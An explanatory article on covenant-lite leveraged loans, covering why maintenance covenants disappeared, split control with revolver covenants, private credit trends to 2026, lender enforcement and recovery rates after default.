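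Regulation after the financial crisis gave banks more reason to sell the loans they arranged. In 2013 US regulators issued guidance on leveraged lending that required stronger underwriting standards, including a review of whether the borrower could reduce its debt. Banks also had to run regular stress tests and keep policies for managing loans they had promised but not yet sold, according to Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025). Tung (2022) argues that changes in bank regulation encouraged banks to arrange loans too risky for them to keep and sell them to other investors. The leveraged loan market grew from about $550bn in 2010 to $1.2tn in 2019.

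Prilmeier and Stulz (2026), in *The Cov-lite Liquidity Advantage*, conjectured that a bank under pressure to hold fewer leveraged loans would write more of them without maintenance covenants, because those are easier to sell. They found that after the crisis, the covenant-lite share rose more at banks that faced stricter regulation, banks that failed a regulatory stress test, and banks that looked more vulnerable in the test's worst scenario, a hypothetical severe recession.

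All the banks were selling to the same yield-hungry investors, so demand for yield doesn't obviously explain why the most heavily regulated banks moved furthest towards covenant-lite lending. But these banks may have differed in other ways, such as serving larger or more indebted borrowers. Rules written after 2008 also can't explain the first wave of covenant-lite lending in 2006 and 2007.

Banks preferred covenant-lite loans while money was plentiful because they were easier to sell. In bad markets, covenant-lite loans may not be easier to sell, as the banks financing Alliance Boots and First Data found in 2007.

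US regulators had thus pushed banks in opposite directions on covenants. They discouraged covenant-lite lending directly, but they also pressed banks to hold fewer risky loans, which made covenant-lite terms more attractive. In December 2025 the OCC and the FDIC, two of the three agencies behind the 2013 guidance, withdrew it. Banks with more freedom to keep loans might write more covenants if the need to sell was the stronger influence, but they should write fewer if the direct discouragement was stronger.

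### Covenants that lenders would not enforce

Davydenko and colleagues suggest that lenders to heavily indebted companies lost little by giving up maintenance covenants. In their model, when a company breaches a covenant, the lender can either enforce it by demanding repayment or waive the breach and let the owners carry on.

In the simplest version, the company can't refinance or renegotiate, so demanding repayment pushes it into bankruptcy, which destroys a fraction α of its assets. If the assets are worth *V* when the covenant trips, enforcing it gets the lender (1 − α)*V*, up to the full amount of the loan. Waiving it leaves the lender with a loan that has no covenant and is worth *D*. The lender enforces only if (1 − α)*V* is greater than *D*.

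Suppose α is 30% and a company worth $600m borrows $500m, with a covenant that trips if its value falls to $550m. Enforcing the covenant at that point would get the lender 70% of $550m, or $385m. If the loan were worth $470m without the covenant, the lender would do better to waive the breach. Enforcement would wipe out the owners' stake, which a waiver would preserve, but it would also lose $165m to bankruptcy.

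The result is different for a company worth $1bn that borrows the same $500m. A covenant could trip at $750m, when bankruptcy would leave $525m, enough to repay the lender in full. Any covenant that trips above $714m (500 ÷ 0.7) makes the loan safe. The lender doesn't need a good estimate of the company's chances, because it can always recover its money in time. In the model, moderately indebted companies agree to covenants because covenants reassure lenders who know less about the business than its managers do.

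No covenant is worth enforcing if *D*/*V* is above 1 − α when the company borrows. With α at 30%, the limit is debt of roughly 70% of the company's value. Davydenko and colleagues took the 30% from an earlier estimate for companies rated BBB, the lowest investment-grade rating. The limit is higher if a cheaper renegotiation replaces bankruptcy, but lower where having many lenders makes renegotiation expensive.

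In a fuller version of the model, the lender can also renegotiate, and the covenant's strictness is set to maximize the company's value. The best strictness first rises with debt and then falls to zero. In one calibration, with bankruptcy costing 10% and renegotiation costing nothing, a covenant adds no value once debt reaches 60% of the company's value. Such a company would break it so often that dealing with the breaches would cost more than the protection was worth. Even when debt is 30% of the company's value, the best covenant adds only about 0.3%.

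The 6,539 loans from 2000 to 2019 that Davydenko and colleagues studied broadly follow this pattern. Covenants were loose for companies with little debt and became stricter as debt rose, but for the 30% of companies with the most debt, the typical loan had no maintenance covenant. Covenant-lite borrowers had more debt than others but less volatile share prices. This supports the claim that debt itself matters, rather than risk in general, and may explain how covenant-lite loans could go to both better-quality companies and more indebted ones. After adjusting for debt, the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that covenant-lite borrowers were more likely to default.

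But the theory fits the sample's debt levels poorly. Three-quarters of the covenant-lite borrowers had a leverage ratio of 57% or less, well short of the 70% benchmark. Buyouts often reach 70%, but most of the sample's financial data come from listed companies. The model also takes the company's investments as given, so it leaves out the danger that owners will gamble with the lenders' money, which was Smith and Warner's reason for covenants. Davydenko and colleagues reply that incurrence covenants deal with that danger, but those covenants limit borrowing and payouts and do little to stop a company from staking its existing business on a risky project.

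The theory alone also can't explain the timing. Highly indebted companies had maintenance covenants in the 1990s, and Demiroglu and James found that buyouts lost them only after 2002. Davydenko and colleagues point to rising debt and to the growing role of funds, which are less able than banks to renegotiate. Their data suggest that the role of funds matters a great deal. Among loans sold mostly to funds, the typical loan had no maintenance covenants once debt was above the middle of the range, while the typical loan with more bank money kept them even at the highest levels of debt.

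Covenants may also have become less informative. *Financial Maintenance Covenants in Bank Loans* (Elkamhi, Popov and Pungaliya, 2022) shows in a model that the best contract has no maintenance covenants if the signals lenders receive about a borrower get poor enough. Tung notes that regulators worried about "add-backs", the upward adjustments that borrowers make to their projected earnings. A limit on debt to EBITDA gives little warning if the borrower can add back enough earnings to stay under it.

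### What the interest rate can reveal

These explanations predict different interest rates, and they also differ on which loans should lose their covenants.

| Explanation | Rate on a covenant-lite loan, compared with a similar loan | Loans that should lose covenants |
|---|---|---|
| Investors reach for yield | Higher | Risky loans generally, when safe assets pay little |
| Renegotiation is costly | Higher at first, then converging as funds buy more loans | Loans with many holders |
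| Covenant-lite loans are easier to sell | Lower | Loans from banks under pressure to sell |
| Lenders wouldn't enforce the covenants | The same | Loans to the most indebted companies |

The evidence on whether covenant-lite loans carry higher interest rates is mixed. Becker and Ivashina found a premium that shrank to zero. Davydenko and colleagues found no difference after adjusting for debt and collateral. Prilmeier and Stulz found lower rates on covenant-lite loans to private companies. Emin and James found the same for leveraged loans generally in *Contracting Costs, Covenant-Lite Lending, and Reputational Capital*, and suggest that a private equity sponsor's reputation can stand in for covenants. But an earlier study by Billett and colleagues found higher rates on deals that included a covenant-lite loan.

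A lower rate doesn't fit well with the yield explanation, since an investor chasing income has no reason to accept both less income and weaker protection. But Prilmeier and Stulz caution that the lower rate could reflect unobserved differences between companies. If lenders gave covenant-lite terms to the companies they trusted most, those companies would have paid less anyway.

The other three explanations are compatible and reinforce one another. Regulation encouraged banks to sell loans to funds that found renegotiation difficult. *Evolution of Debt Financing toward Less Regulated Financial Intermediaries* attributes the shift in lending from banks to other lenders mainly to regulation. In Davydenko and colleagues' model, covenants stop being useful at a lower level of debt when renegotiation costs more, so more companies would have exceeded that level as funds replaced banks. Competition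 then passed the savings on to borrowers, who by 2014 were paying nothing extra to go without covenants.

A premium of zero doesn't rule out yield-seeking, though that explanation fits less easily because it treats the lost covenants as a mistake. Lenders would charge nothing for dropping a covenant if it had no value to them or if they wrongly thought it had none. Their later losses are better evidence. Moody's reported average recoveries of 57% on covenant-lite loans between 2023 and mid-2025, compared with 66% on loans with maintenance covenants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Private Equity Leans on Weaker Credit Safeguards, Moody's Says* (2025). However, these averages don't separate the effect of the covenants from that of the borrowers' other debts.

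### Private credit against syndicated loans in 2026

A private credit fund that holds a whole loan doesn't need to coordinate with other lenders or keep the loan easy to sell. If lenders gave up maintenance covenants only because of those needs, private lenders should have kept them, and in 2021 most still did.

The largest private loans have moved the other way. Proskauer's *Private Credit Deep Dives* (2023), by a law firm active in private credit, reports that European funds with growing amounts of money to invest had to match the terms of syndicated loans, which banks arrange and sell widely, at the top end of the market. Until two or three years earlier, a maintenance covenant was one of the main differences between the two kinds of loan. Competition seems to be the better explanation, since these lenders could renegotiate as easily as before.

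Banks and investors in syndicated loans were winning back business from private lenders in 2026. In the third quarter, borrowers used the syndicated market to refinance $16.39bn of private loans, and used private loans to refinance only $2.60bn of syndicated ones, according to PitchBook data in a Reuters report carried by KSL. New private lending fell 28% from a year earlier, to an estimated $49.77bn. Private funds had raised $129.15bn in the first nine months of the year, the most for that period in records going back to 2016.

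Lenders with more money and fewer loans to make have a strong reason to offer the terms borrowers want. The refinancing figures don't show whether borrowers left for lower rates or looser covenants. A private lender could in principle have kept both the borrower and the covenant by cutting its rate. But private credit funds attract investors by promising higher returns than the syndicated market offers, so they may find it easier to give up a covenant than half a point of interest.

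## Covenants kept for only some of the lenders

The revolver that accompanies a covenant-lite term loan usually still has a maintenance covenant, which only the revolver's lenders can enforce, waive or change. *Concentration of Control Rights in Leveraged Loan Syndicates* (Berlin, Nini and Yu, 2019) calls this arrangement split control rights.

### How the split works

In 2014 the magazine publisher Time Inc. borrowed $1.2bn to separate from its parent, Time Warner. The deal combined a $500m revolver with a $700m term loan meant for institutional investors. The credit agreement barred Time from letting its secured debt, net of cash, rise above 2.75 times EBITDA. But this covenant was for the benefit of the revolver lenders only, and they could amend or waive it without anyone else's consent.

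After a breach, term lenders can typically act only if the revolver lenders fail to reach a deal with the company and demand repayment. A cross-acceleration clause then lets the term lenders demand repayment too, as Proskauer's *Private credit deep dives leverage covenants and auto resets* explains.

Roughly two-thirds of the split deals that Berlin and colleagues studied used a single agreement like Time's. In the rest, the loans had separate agreements, for example because a company with an existing revolver had added a covenant-lite term loan.

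In the deals studied, the term loan and the revolver had an equal claim on the collateral. If the banks that provide the revolver make a struggling company stop paying dividends, the term lenders benefit too. But the two groups' interests can conflict. The banks might grant a waiver in return for a smaller credit line, which would limit their own losses but leave the company with less cash to pay the term lenders.

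### Staying under the threshold

Many revolver covenants are springing covenants, which apply only if the company has drawn more than a set share of the revolver at the end of a quarter. The most common share is 40%, according to *Lending & Secured Finance 2026* (Montgomery and Lyon, 2026). Montgomery and Lyon are Proskauer lawyers who track the terms of the private loans their firm works on.

Suppose the company in the first section's example owes $450m of its $500m debt on a covenant-lite term loan and the other $50m on a $100m revolver. The revolver has a covenant that limits total debt to 6.5 times EBITDA and applies only when the company has drawn more than $40m. If EBITDA falls from $100m to $70m, the ratio rises to 7.1. The company then breaches the covenant, and the revolver's banks can refuse to lend any more.

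If the company had drawn only $40m, its debt would be 7.0 times EBITDA. That is still over the limit, but the test would not apply. The company therefore has a strong reason to get its drawings down by $10m, and it has several ways to do so:

- It can repay $10m just before the quarter ends and borrow it again soon afterwards.
- Some agreements let the company repay after the quarter has ended, provided it does so before it sends the lenders its compliance certificate, the document that reports its covenant calculations.
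- Others let it subtract its cash. With $15m in the bank, its $50m of drawings would count as $35m, and it wouldn't have to repay anything.
- Agreements often leave some borrowing out of the count, such as certain letters of credit (bank guarantees of payment) and, for two to four quarters, money drawn on the day the loan began. If the company drew $12m that day to help pay for its buyout, only $38m would count at first.

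A company that is losing money will eventually need to draw the rest of its revolver, which will trigger the covenant. Berlin and colleagues cite a Fitch finding that the typical revolver was more than 90% drawn in bankruptcy. The banks therefore get their rights, but perhaps only after the company has used up its other cash.

### Whether the remaining covenant has any force

Berlin and colleagues read the loan agreements for 946 leveraged deals made between 2005 and 2014. They looked at all of a company's loans together, because a study of term loans alone would miss the covenant in the revolver. Only about 1% of the deals had no maintenance covenant. Split control, in which only the revolver's lenders have the covenant, was much more common. It rose from 1% of deals in 2005 to 12% in 2007, disappeared in 2008 and 2009, and passed one-third in 2014. Using a commercial loan database, they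 also found it in most institutional loans through the middle of 2018.

One argument for keeping covenants for only some of the lenders is that it helps lenders avoid the cost of negotiating among many funds. Between 2006 and 2010, companies with an institutional loan paid on average more than three times as much in fees as other companies to amend a loan after a breach.

About 6.1% of borrowers with split control still reported a covenant violation within two years, compared with 7.8% of all companies in the sample, and the gap disappeared after adjusting for industry, credit rating and date. But only about 114 of the deals had split control, so the 6.1% represents six or seven companies, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

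The terms of the agreements are stronger evidence. More than half of the split deals had an ordinary revolver covenant that applied every quarter. Another 23% had a springing covenant and a borrowing base, which caps drawings at a percentage of the company's receivables and inventory. Banks often check the borrowing base weekly or monthly. In the remaining deals, the covenant took effect once drawings reached a set share of the line, with a median of 17.5% and a maximum of 30%. The covenants were looser than those in other leveraged deals, but about as strict as those in syndicated loans generally.

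The banks also had reason to monitor borrowers. In split deals, the agent (the bank that leads negotiations for the group) kept an average of more than 26% of the revolver, a larger share than in other deals.

Like the earlier studies of breaches, this one mostly leaves out private companies, which were probably the borrowers in nearly 90% of the deals whose agreements Berlin and colleagues couldn't find.

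### Moody's review of newer loans

In its review of loans from 2024 and 2025, reported by Bloomberg Law, Moody's also measured how loose revolver covenants had become. According to Wallstreetcn's *Moodys Warns* (2026), nearly half of the deals with a revolver covenant set the limit above 8 times EBITDA, 26% set it above 9 times, and 11% set it at 10 times or more. In a sample from 2019 and 2020, the limits generally ranged from 4 to 7.35 times.

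The table applies these limits to the company in the example, which pays $45m of interest a year.

| Limit on debt to EBITDA | EBITDA at which the company breaches it | Fall in EBITDA | EBITDA left after interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 times | $76.9m | 23% | $31.9m |
| 8 times | $62.5m | 38% | $17.5m |
| 9 times | $55.6m | 44% | $10.6m |
| 10 times | $50.0m | 50% | $5.0m |
| 15 times | $33.3m | 67% | –$11.7m |

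At 10 times, the company would have $5m left after interest to cover its taxes and new equipment. At 15 times, which Moody's saw in some private loans, it would already lack the cash to pay its interest. The covenant could then trip after the missed payment it was supposed to warn of.

The table overstates the slack for companies that start with more debt. If a buyout begins at 7 times EBITDA, a limit of 10 times allows EBITDA to fall by 30%, not 50%. Higher starting debt probably explains some of the double-digit limits, because Moody's found them mainly in buyouts and in loans that companies took out to pay their owners a dividend. It is unlikely to explain all of the change since 2019, because buyouts carried heavy debt then too.

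The usual springing threshold has also risen, to 40% of the line. That is higher than in the 2019–2020 sample and higher than the threshold of any springing covenant without a borrowing base in Berlin and colleagues' data. Their conclusion that springing covenants gave borrowers little room to escape scrutiny was reasonable for loans made up to 2014, but it is much less convincing for the loans Moody's reviewed.

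### Private credit and the size of the borrower

Larger private loans have also been moving to springing covenants, even though, as Montgomery and Lyon point out, the same fund often provides both the term loan and the revolver.

In Proskauer's deals with companies that had EBITDA above $50m, the share without an ordinary maintenance covenant rose from 10% in 2023 to 48% in 2025. Many deals were "covenant-loose", meaning that the company's results would have to fall very far before it breached the limit. If these were separate from the deals without an ordinary maintenance covenant, few loans of this size still have a covenant that could give an early warning.

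| Year | No ordinary maintenance covenant | Covenant-loose | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10% | 54% | 36% |
| 2024 | 38% | 43% | 19% |
| 2025 | 48% | 42% | 10% |

Montgomery and Lyon caution that these figures, which come from one law firm's clients, may not reflect the wider market. In Europe, covenant-lite terms were not yet typical of private loans, according to Latham & Watkins' *Lending and Secured Finance 2025* (2025).

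Loans to smaller companies keep more protection. Some covenants have step-downs, which lower the maximum ratio of debt to earnings over time. Of the 2025 deals with step-downs, 64% were for companies with EBITDA below $50m. Smaller borrowers also have less freedom over how they calculate EBITDA. About half of their agreements capped the one-off costs they could add back, compared with 26% of larger companies' agreements.

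Larger companies can get better terms because they often ask for offers from both private lenders and the syndicated market before choosing.

### Covenant defaults in the third quarter of 2026

Where private loans still have maintenance covenants, borrowers have been breaching them more often. The investment bank Houlihan Lokey, which values private loans for their holders, found that defaults rose from 0.8% of outstanding principal in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.5% in the third. Its count includes covenant breaches as well as missed payments, and breaches accounted for about 98% of the increase (Noto 2026, *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress*). Since most breaches end in renegotiation, losses did not necessarily rise as much.

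Among companies with EBITDA below $100m, the default rate rose from 3.0% to 3.9%. Larger companies had fewer defaults. Houlihan Lokey (2026) attributed a similar second-quarter gap to the stronger performance of the largest borrowers.

Smaller companies' earnings do swing more. Among borrowers with EBITDA of $10m to $20m, 18% have lost over a quarter of their EBITDA since their loans began, compared with 8% in the next group up, mid-sized companies. A loss of that size would breach a covenant with the 23% cushion in the first row of the table of limits. A company without such a covenant can't default by breaching it, so some of the difference in default rates between large and small borrowers must reflect the terms of their loans. A low default rate among large companies is therefore weaker evidence of their health than it appears.

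In another index, which tracks 746 loans, the default rate fell from 2.51% to 2.41% in the same quarter (Proskauer, 2026). The rate fell from 2.4% to 1.7% among companies with EBITDA of $50m or more, but rose from 1.9% to 2.2% among those with EBITDA below $25m. The two indexes cover different loans, so it is uncertain whether the overall default rate rose, but both show conditions worsening for small borrowers.

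### When lenders enforce

A breach matters only if lenders act on it. *Lender Forbearance* (Bird, Ertan and colleagues, 2020) estimates that lenders enforced about 11% of covenant breaches in a sample of 5,171 loan deals from 1996 to 2008. It compares companies just inside and just outside their covenant limits, as calculated from their accounts, and checks whether they disclosed a violation with material consequences, such as a fee or changed terms. The enforcement rate ranged from 5% to 18% over the period and was highest when credit was scarcest.

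This seems to conflict with Griffin, Nini and Smith's finding that nearly half of violations led to some consequence for the borrower. But Griffin and colleagues started with violations that companies had disclosed, while Bird and colleagues also counted unreported breaches. Some of the unreported ones may not have been breaches, because loan agreements often define EBITDA more generously than the accounts do. Bird and colleagues accept that their estimate is imprecise and put more weight on which lenders enforce than on the exact rate.

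Lenders enforced covenants less often when more of them had to agree. Bird and colleagues calculated the smallest number of lenders whose votes could approve action on each loan. Lender groups with more restrictive voting requirements were 4.0 percentage points less likely to enforce a covenant after a breach, a large difference given an average enforcement rate of 11%.

Split control reduces the number of lenders needed for a majority. The revolvers in Berlin and colleagues' split deals had fewer than ten lenders on average. If nine banks share a revolver, with the agent holding 26% and the others holding equal shares, the agent and three other banks make a majority. This suggests that lenders enforce a covenant more readily when a few banks control it. That is an inference, because Bird and colleagues' data end before split control became common.

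Having few lenders doesn't help much when the borrower can easily leave. Bird and colleagues found that lenders were less likely to enforce covenants against companies with other sources of funding, and more likely to do so against companies they had an established relationship with. A private fund that holds a whole loan doesn't need other lenders' votes, but if it charges a large company for a waiver, the company may refinance in the syndicated market. A small company usually can't, so its lender has a tighter covenant and more power to use it.

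## What creditors recovered when covenant-lite borrowers defaulted

After a default, lenders have recovered a smaller share of what they were owed (a lower recovery rate) on covenant-lite loans than on loans with maintenance covenants in most of the samples that researchers and rating agencies have studied. The gap is usually about 10 percentage points. It is much less clear how much of it comes from the missing covenants, because covenant-lite loans also tend to rank lower among a company's debts and go to different kinds of borrower.

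### Why a later default could leave less to recover

The usual argument is that without an early trigger, a failing company defaults later, when less of its value is left. Suppose a buyer would pay six times EBITDA for the company in the first section, which owes $500m. When its covenant trips, at EBITDA of $76.9m, the company is worth about $461m, or 92% of the debt. Without a covenant, and assuming no other cash or costs, it defaults only when EBITDA drops below the $45m it owes in interest. By then it is worth $270m, or 54% of the debt.

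Real differences should be much smaller, since lenders rarely force a sale at the first breach. According to the LSTA (2018), S&P has suggested that lenders instead raise the margin in return for waiving the breach, and the extra interest makes the company run out of cash a little sooner, when its earnings are still higher. One more percentage point would cost this company $5m a year, so it would fail when EBITDA fell to $50m instead of $45m. It would then be worth $300m, and the lenders would recover 60% instead of 54%.

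The extra interest can also cause a default. If EBITDA bottomed out at $48m and then improved, the company would survive on its original loan but not on the more expensive one. Covenants might therefore raise both the recovery rate and the number of defaults, so a higher recovery rate alone wouldn't show that lenders were better off.

Lenders can also use a breach to stop a company from wasting money. *Creditor control rights and resource allocation within firms*, a study in the Journal of Financial Economics, used US Census Bureau records to track individual sites of companies that broke covenants. After a breach, the companies cut many jobs and sold or closed sites more often. The cuts fell mainly on underperforming sites and on those outside the company's main business. If a company makes such cuts long before it fails, there should be more left for its lenders.

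### Estimates from the first defaults

Before many covenant-lite borrowers had defaulted, S&P estimated that creditors would recover about 8–14% less from them than from equivalent borrowers with full maintenance covenants. The financial news site Risk.net reported the estimate in *Cov-lite loans will lead to lower recoveries, says S&P*. S&P published the research on 17 July, most likely in 2007, as the first wave of covenant-lite lending was ending.

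The estimate was a forecast, and it could mean percentage points or a percentage of the recovery itself. Shiloh Bates, chief investment officer of the investment firm Flat Rock Global, recalls that CLO managers in 2000 could reasonably expect to recover about 80 cents on the dollar (Swedroe, 2026). Starting from 80 cents, a loss of 8 to 14 points would leave 66 to 72 cents, while a loss of 8% to 14% would leave 69 to 74 cents.

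S&P Global Ratings' *Leveraged Finance* (2018) noted that covenant-lite loans had shown no extra recovery risk in the previous downturn. But analysts considered that evidence inconclusive because there were few cases and covenant-lite borrowers at the time were generally thought to be more creditworthy.

S&P then compared loans that had defaulted since the financial crisis. The LSTA reported that lenders recovered an average of 71.6% on 17 covenant-lite loans and 82.2% on 11 loans with maintenance covenants. S&P warned that outliers could skew such a small sample. Lenders recovered almost everything on two of the 11 loans, to the gunmaker Colt Defense and the software company Aspect Software. If they recovered 100% on both, the other nine averaged about 78%, and excluding the two narrows the gap from nearly 11 points to less than 7.

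The result also depends on when analysts measure recovery. Some use the price at which a loan trades about 30 days after default, because it is available quickly. Others wait until the bankruptcy ends and value the lenders' claims then. Fitch used both methods for loans that defaulted in 2016, according to the LSTA (2018). After 30 days, covenant-lite loans traded at 64% of the amount owed, and loans with covenants at 83%. By the time the companies emerged from bankruptcy, the order had reversed, with covenant-lite loans worth 82% and the others 63%.

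Most of the 2016 defaults were in energy and retail, where loan prices had fallen sharply during the downturn, so the early prices may have been too low. These companies also tended to have a credit line, secured on their inventory or oil reserves, that had its own covenants and was repaid before the covenant-lite loan. The LSTA thought Fitch's figures might support the view that a loan's repayment priority matters more than its covenants.

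There is good evidence that recovery on a loan depends on its debt cushion, the share of the company's debt that ranks below it. If a company worth $300m owes $500m, all of it first-lien, the lenders recover 60%. If only $300m is first-lien, the first-lien lenders recover everything and the junior lenders absorb the whole loss. Research by S&P's loan data service found that loans with a 75% cushion recovered 93% on average, compared with 69% for loans with a cushion of 25% or less. In large buyouts, the cushion below first-lien loans fell from 35% in 2007 to 22% in 2017. Recoveries would probably have fallen over that period even if lenders had kept every covenant.

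### Comparing loans of equal rank

Emin, James and Dominique Badoer studied more cases than S&P and accounted for each loan's rank. They matched leveraged loans to Moody's records of US bankruptcies between 2005 and 2018, which gave them a sample of 216 term loans from 119 bankruptcies. The 156 loans with maintenance covenants recovered 67.6% on average, and the 60 covenant-lite loans recovered 55.9%. The medians were further apart, at 76.3% and 50.2%.

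But the covenant-lite loans also ranked lower. Moody's ranks each of a company's debts by its claim on the collateral, with 1 as the best. The average was 1.37 for loans with covenants and 1.82 for covenant-lite loans. At least half of the covenant-lite loans ranked second or lower, although only 30% were junior-lien or unsecured. The other loans that ranked second or lower were presumably first-lien loans that ranked behind some other debt, such as a credit line with first claim on the inventory.

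After adjusting for rank, Emin and James found no statistically significant difference in recoveries between covenant-lite and other loans. They took this to suggest that covenant-lite loans recover about as much as other loans of equal rank.

The estimates are too imprecise to establish whether covenant-lite terms lowered recoveries. When the researchers adjusted for rank alone, covenant-lite loans recovered 4.0 points more than the others. When they also adjusted for the year, the industry, the company's total debt and how the bankruptcy ended, covenant-lite loans recovered 7.8 points less, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20 points less to about 5 points more. Among the 129 loans with the best rank, the two estimates were 5.8 and 6.7 points less. These results are compatible with no effect, but also with one as large as the raw gap.

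### Sponsors with a reputation to protect

Covenant-lite borrowers in the same study paid less interest. In buyouts and acquisitions by sponsor-owned companies, margins on first-lien covenant-lite loans were 0.43 to 0.65 percentage points lower than on comparable loans with covenants, or $2.2m to $3.3m a year on a $500m loan. Lenders would hardly have accepted less interest if they expected much lower recoveries, unless they also expected far fewer defaults.

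Emin and James suggest that these lenders were relying on the sponsor's reputation. Sponsors averaged 1.9 leveraged loan deals a year, compared with 0.5 for other borrowers. A sponsor that strips assets from a failing company may find it harder to borrow for its next purchase.

Their model compares what an owner can gain by taking value out of a failing company with what it would lose by giving up its good name. The owner protects its reputation if

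λX < (γ ÷ r) × p × q × b

On the left, *X* is the company's value when business goes badly, and λ is the fraction of each diverted dollar that reaches the owner. On the right, γ is the owner's chance each year of finding a new company to buy, and *r* is the rate at which the owner discounts future profits. *p* is the chance that the owner can improve that company, and *q* is the chance that the company then does well. *b* is the owner's benefit from borrowing heavily on trust instead of borrowing the small amount that lenders would offer an owner they didn't trust.

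Suppose a failing company is worth $200m and its sponsor would keep 25 cents of each dollar it diverted, or $50m if it diverted everything. With γ = 0.8, *r* = 10%, *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.8 and *b* = $20m, the sponsor's reputation is worth $64m, so it leaves the money for the lenders. If the sponsor expects to find only half as many deals from now on, its reputation is worth $32m, and it takes the money.

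The second case illustrates a warning that Emin and James give at the end of their paper. Reputation, which takes the place of covenants, is probably worth least in a downturn, when sponsors expect few new deals. Defaults are also most common then, so reputation protects lenders least when a covenant would be most valuable.

Some evidence suggests that reputation matters. Sponsors with a larger share of the market were more likely to get covenant-lite terms. When more of a sponsor's funds fell into the bottom quarter of their peer group, the sponsor became about 5.6 percentage points less likely to get those terms on later deals. But large sponsors may simply have more bargaining power. Emin and James reply that if this were the explanation, lenders would have lost more after defaults, which they did not find. However, their test included only 60 covenant-lite loans, so it could easily have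 missed such losses.

### Bankruptcies with no breach beforehand

Griffin and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by checking whether companies had broken a covenant before going bankrupt. They matched their records of covenant violations to 403 bankruptcies between 1997 and 2020. About half of the companies had reported a violation in the year before bankruptcy.

Creditors recovered 7 to 11 percentage points less when the borrower had not violated a covenant before defaulting than when it had. The raw gap was 11.4 points, or about 10 after adjusting for year, industry and other borrower characteristics. These figures cover all of a company's debts, including its bonds. The average recovery was 54%, so a 10-point gap makes creditors' losses about a fifth larger.

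A company with no reported violation did not necessarily have a covenant-lite loan. It may have collapsed within a single quarter, before breaching a covenant, and a sudden collapse might leave less for creditors under any contract. The comparison supports the idea that an early breach helps lenders, but it can't separate the benefit of the breach from the effect of a slower decline.

Breaches had become much rarer over the same period. In 2001, 18% of US listed companies reported a violation, compared with about 5% from 2012 onwards. The average loan had about 2.75 financial covenants in the late 1990s and just over 1.5 by 2016, and the tightest of them left the borrower about three times as much room as before.

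### What false alarms cost

If more than half of covenant violations lead only to a waiver, most of those violations could have disappeared without costing lenders much protection. Griffin and colleagues compare a covenant to a medical test, which can miss a disease or send a healthy patient for further examination. They treat a company as distressed if its lenders responded to a breach by significantly changing the loan, or if it went bankrupt within a year without a breach.

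In the late 1990s, covenants flagged over 70% of distressed companies and falsely flagged more than 5% of the others each year. By 2019 the false-alarm rate had fallen below 0.5%, but covenants had flagged only about half of distressed companies since the financial crisis. The table applies these rates to 1,000 companies, of which 36 are distressed, about the same proportion as in the study.

| | Late-1990s covenants | Covenants around 2019 |
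|---|---|---|
| Distressed companies caught | 25 | 18 |
| Distressed companies missed | 11 | 18 |
| False alarms | 48 | 5 |

The looser covenants miss 7 more distressed companies but raise 43 fewer false alarms, so they are better only if a false alarm costs more than about a sixth as much as a missed case. If a missed case lowers recovery by 10 points, creditors of a company that owes $500m lose $50m, and a false alarm would have to cost more than about $8m.

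A waiver fee of half a percent would cost the borrower $2.5m, but the lenders would receive that money. The other burdens are harder to measure. The lenders have to investigate the company and agree among themselves, and its managers have to spend time negotiating. A breach also lets lenders exploit a sound borrower. Griffin and colleagues cite Chodorow-Reich and Falato, who found that during the financial crisis, less healthy lenders were more likely to cut credit after a breach, even to healthy companies.

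On these rough figures, false alarms would have to cost far more than the fee to justify the looser covenants. But the $50m figure holds only if the missing breach caused the whole 10-point gap. If it caused a quarter of the gap, the break-even cost would be about $2m.

The comparison also doesn't account for differences between the borrowers in the two periods. Listed companies were larger and healthier by 2019, and renegotiation probably costs more for large companies with many lenders. Griffin and colleagues attribute 68% of the fall in violations to observable changes, including a drop in the number of distressed companies. They think investor optimism while interest rates were low explains part of the rest. They consider the overall cost to lenders fairly mild because fewer false alarms accounted for 61% of the total fall, while a lower rate of catching distressed companies accounted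 for 14%.

Their data end in 2019 and leave out most sponsor-owned companies, as do the data in the other studies of breaches. Sponsor-owned companies account for most covenant-lite defaults since 2019.

### Moody's figures for 2023 to 2025

For 2023 to mid-2025, Moody's reported average recoveries of 57% on first-lien covenant-lite loans and 66% on first-lien loans with maintenance covenants. The sample was 31 completed bankruptcies and 48 distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company's lenders accept new debt on worse terms to avoid a bankruptcy. Only seven of the loans had maintenance covenants, according to InvestmentNews.

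The 66% average is therefore fragile. If one of the seven loans had recovered 63 points less, the gap would have disappeared. Moody's longer record is more persuasive. Since the 2008 financial crisis, it shows average recoveries of 64% for covenant-lite loans and 75% for loans with covenants. That 11-point gap is close to the ones S&P and Emin and James found before adjusting for other factors.

Moody's analysts explain the gap much as the earlier theory does. They say weak borrowers without covenants can delay or avoid bankruptcy, but often restructure later, after a "significant deterioration" in value. Some borrowers also use the time to move assets or add debt in ways that hurt their existing lenders.

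### Why the estimates differ

The table sets out the direct comparisons between the two kinds of loan.

| Source of the figures | Defaults covered | Measure | Covenant-lite | With covenants | Covenant-lite recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P, in LSTA | 28 loans since the financial crisis | Recovery after default | 71.6% | 82.2% | 11 points lower |
| Fitch, in LSTA | 2016 defaults | Price after 30 days | 64% | 83% | 19 points lower |
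| Fitch, in LSTA | 2016 defaults | Price on leaving bankruptcy | 82% | 63% | 19 points higher |
| Emin and James | 216 loans, 2005–2018 | Recovery in bankruptcy | 55.9% | 67.6% | 12 points lower |
| Moody's, in InvestmentNews | Since the 2008 crisis | Long-term average | 64% | 75% | 11 points lower |
| Moody's, in InvestmentNews | 2023 to mid-2025 | Average, first-lien loans | 57% | 66% | 9 points lower |

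Differences in repayment rank probably explain much of the disagreement. Moody's compared only first-lien loans in its recent sample, which removes the effect of second-lien loans. But a first-lien loan can still rank behind a credit line that has first claim on part of the collateral, and it can have very little junior debt beneath it to absorb losses. If a comparison ignored either factor, losses caused by the company's debt structure would look like an effect of the covenants.

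Which companies got covenant-lite loans could bias the results in either direction. Because the first wave of borrowers was strong, it would make the loans look safer than they were. By 2025 most rated covenant-lite borrowers belonged to sponsors, and buyouts usually start with a lot of debt, so the company can repay less of it when the business shrinks. But a sponsor that wants to borrow again may treat lenders better than an owner with no such plans. Only a comparison of similar companies with and without covenants could separate these effects, but since 2019 almost every large sponsor-owned borrower has been covenant-lite.

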